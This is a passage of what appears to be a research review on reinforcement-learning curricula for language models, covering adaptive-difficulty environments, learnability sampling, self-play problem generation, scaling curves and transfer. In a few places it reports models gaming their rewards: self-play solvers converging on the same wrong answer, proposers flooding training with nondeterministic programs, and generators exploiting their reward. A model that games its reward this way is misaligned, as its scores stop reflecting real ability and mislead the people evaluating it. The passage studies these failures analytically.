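The network could still improve when its training problems changed, so the plateau was not a fixed limit. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from adaptive difficulty, because RLVE also introduced hundreds of new kinds of problem. A run on the same 400 environments with fixed difficulty would have separated the two effects. A different team trained the model that continued on the old problems, so the training methods may also have differed.

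A second comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning. After the same number of steps, training on RLVE gave an average score about 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K. The RLVE-trained model did better on programming and logic and about equally well on AIME. DeepMath contains only maths, so RLVE's wider range of subjects may explain part of the difference.

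Both gains are modest and come from small models. The runs also end too early to show when RLVE itself would saturate. RLVE depends on experts to write its environments, because those written by language models often had ambiguous problems or unreliable checkers.

Later projects try to reduce this labour. *SCALER* (2026) turns existing programming problems into environments with adjustable difficulty, and replaces an environment when its difficulty stops rising or its problems become consistently trivial or unlearnable. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combines environments by using the answer to one problem as the input to the next. 400 environments give up to 160,000 ordered pairs, though many would not be compatible. As with generated mazes, the number of combinations is a poor measure of the number of new skills.

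### Choosing learnable problems from a fixed set

Foster and colleagues adapted Sampling for Learnability to language models. For each batch, their method draws four times as many problems as it needs, lets the model attempt each one eight times, and keeps the quarter with the highest learnability. Unlike dynamic sampling, it also removes problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

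They tested it with PPO, GRPO and VinePPO, a version of PPO that estimates values by making extra attempts from partway through an answer. MATH contains 12,000 competition problems, and ORZ57K is a mixture of 57,000 problems.

| Algorithm and training set | Test accuracy without the method | Test accuracy with it | Steps needed to match the best result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 40% as many |
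| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 53% |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 31% |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 30% |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 67% |

The extra attempts lengthened each PPO step from 220 to 280 seconds, so the method saved a smaller share of time than of steps. On MATH, PPO with this method still matched ordinary PPO's best result in about half the time.

The method did not overcome the limits of a finite set of training problems. As the models mastered GSM8K, problems with high learnability became hard to find, and VinePPO needed twice as many candidates to fill its batches. The relative gap between training and test accuracy also stayed about the same. When the researchers stored learnable problems and refreshed the store only occasionally, as Sampling for Learnability does in games, the models overfitted badly.

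Learnability can also be high when there is little to gain. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the most a model can improve from one update is proportional to learnability, but this doesn't guarantee that it will improve at all. They applied their method to Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, on its existing problem set. Many problems were still highly learnable, but the model barely improved. They suggest that it may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old problems as it learned new ones.

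ProRL-1.5B-v2 was about the same size and had also been trained heavily, but it improved when RLVE gave it new environments. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but they suggest that a heavily trained model gains more from new kinds of problems than from a better selection of old ones.

### Models that set their own problems

A language model can also write its own training problems, which removes the need for hand-written generators. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, describes two such systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, neither of which uses problems written by people. In both, a proposer writes problems near the limit of a solver's ability, the solver tries to solve them, and both learn from the results.

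This approach is prone to collapse. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using a 4-billion-parameter model in a system similar to Absolute Zero. The proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. A filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward depends either on the real output or on how many of its 16 answers agree.

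| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | 0.71 |
| On | Agreement among answers | 0.67 |
| Off | Real output | 0.002–0.006 |
| Off | Agreement among answers | 0.002–0.007 |

Accuracy was about 0.14 before training, so the runs without a filter destroyed an ability the model already had. When the reward depended on agreement, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When the reward depended on the real output, the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run, so even a correct prediction could be marked wrong. This second failure disappeared in a simple artificial language where every program has exactly one output.

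The filter had to be strict. In runs that rewarded agreement, accuracy was still 0.65 when the filter let through 20% of invalid programs, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%. Average accuracy over a broader set of tests did not show this failure, because it was still slightly above its starting level at 40%.

Even the stable runs stopped improving. One learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then learned more slowly by replaying old ones until about step 440, when it stagnated. By the end, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training set. Pu and colleagues attribute the stagnation mainly to a shortage of problems of suitable difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

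Problems can also look new without requiring new reasoning. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play systems often check for repetition only within the current batch, so they return to the same problems in later rounds. They also compare problems by their wording rather than by the reasoning needed to solve them. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists other explanations for plateaus, including a problem generator that learns to exploit its reward and a solver whose answers become less varied.

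### Keeping generated problems relevant

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found both of these last two failures in long runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. For each theorem that the solver has not yet proved, a second copy of the model, the conjecturer, writes a simpler related one. A third copy, the guide, rates how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem is. The conjecturer's reward is

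reward = (1 − s) × guide's rating

where s is the solver's success rate on the new theorem. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch.

Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the theorems. The new method proved almost 10% of them in 8 million attempts, and curves fitted to the results put its eventual limit 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing parts of the method had different effects:

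- **No guide:** The conjecturer produced more solvable theorems, but over 80% of them had conclusions that joined several statements with "or". Fewer than 10% of the original theorems did. The estimated limit fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, only slightly more than the uncertainty in the fit.
- **No target theorem and no guide:** The conjecturer still produced difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.
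- **No training for the conjecturer:** The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it produced. The result was better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than the version without a guide.

The second result matters for adaptive difficulty because the solver had plenty of problems at a suitable level, but they did not help with the target theorems.

The learning algorithm also mattered. With an algorithm called CISPO, the solver's answers became so uniform that it either almost always or almost never solved each theorem. The conjecturer then earned almost no reward and could not learn which theorems were useful.

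After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. But the small model had trained on these theorems, making well over a thousand attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues also counted a theorem as solved if the model proved it at any point in training, so their curves measure progress on the training problems, not on held-out tasks.

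### Scaling curves with a ceiling

The formula they used for their estimates comes from earlier work on how reinforcement learning improves with computation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the success rate R on held-out problems after an amount of computation C with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a model achieves 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that amount and 94% at four times.

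An 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems for 100,000 GPU hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. This supports the formula over a doubling of computation, but the ceiling is still an extrapolation.

Several changes raised the fitted ceiling:

- **Loss function:** Two newer functions, including CISPO, had much higher ceilings than DAPO's in the initial comparison.
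- **Numerical precision:** More precise calculations in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, by reducing small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model.
- **Length of answers:** Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to better final results.
- **Batch size:** Larger batches learned more slowly at first and reached a higher ceiling, much as in Kinetix. With smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early, even while scores on held-out problems from the training set continued to improve.
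- **Model size:** A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of its reinforcement learning computation.

The evidence on choosing problems is mixed. In a separate test, permanently dropping problems once the model succeeded on at least 90% of its attempts raised the fitted ceiling. But when the researchers removed one part at a time from their full method, most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. They conclude that curricula and several other common techniques mostly affect how quickly a model approaches its ceiling. This agrees with Foster and colleagues, who found larger savings in steps than gains in accuracy.

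The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Khatri and colleagues selected problems from an existing set and did not generate harder ones as the model improved, so their curves don't show where the ceiling would be for a method like RLVE.

### Environments for agents that use tools

A maths environment only has to check a final answer. An agent that edits files or operates other software changes its environment as it works, so a task generator has to create a working environment as well as a problem. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) draws this distinction and generates such environments from mechanisms whose solutions are already known.

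Difficulty is hard to control in these environments. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a language model writes a task in a single pass, a model of similar ability can often solve it, however complicated the wording. Its method starts with a blueprint instead. The resulting tasks vary widely in difficulty, distinguish stronger models from weaker ones and still challenge leading models.

Challenging tasks are useful for testing agents, but agents may not learn from them. The benchmark gains in *GenEnv* and the gains on unfamiliar tools in *DIVE* are more direct evidence of learning.

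### Do the gains carry over to unrelated tasks?

Training on RLVE's puzzles improved scores on maths, programming and logic benchmarks, so the gains carried over to other kinds of reasoning. Results from larger models are less consistent. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tasks outside maths and programming, one model got better while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help with everything else.

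The researchers also measured how many problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On maths, this number often fell even though the models succeeded more often on a single attempt. On BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved before training, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

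They trace these mixed results to changes in which strategies the models use. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. Maths training improves a model's performance on another task if it favours a strategy that also suits that task, and worsens it if it suppresses the strategy that task needs.

Training narrowed the range, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have used some of these strategies with more attempts. Cheng and colleagues used a fixed set of problems, so they did not test whether adaptive difficulty reduces or worsens such losses. RLVE's rule would not detect such losses, because it tracks accuracy only in the training environments.
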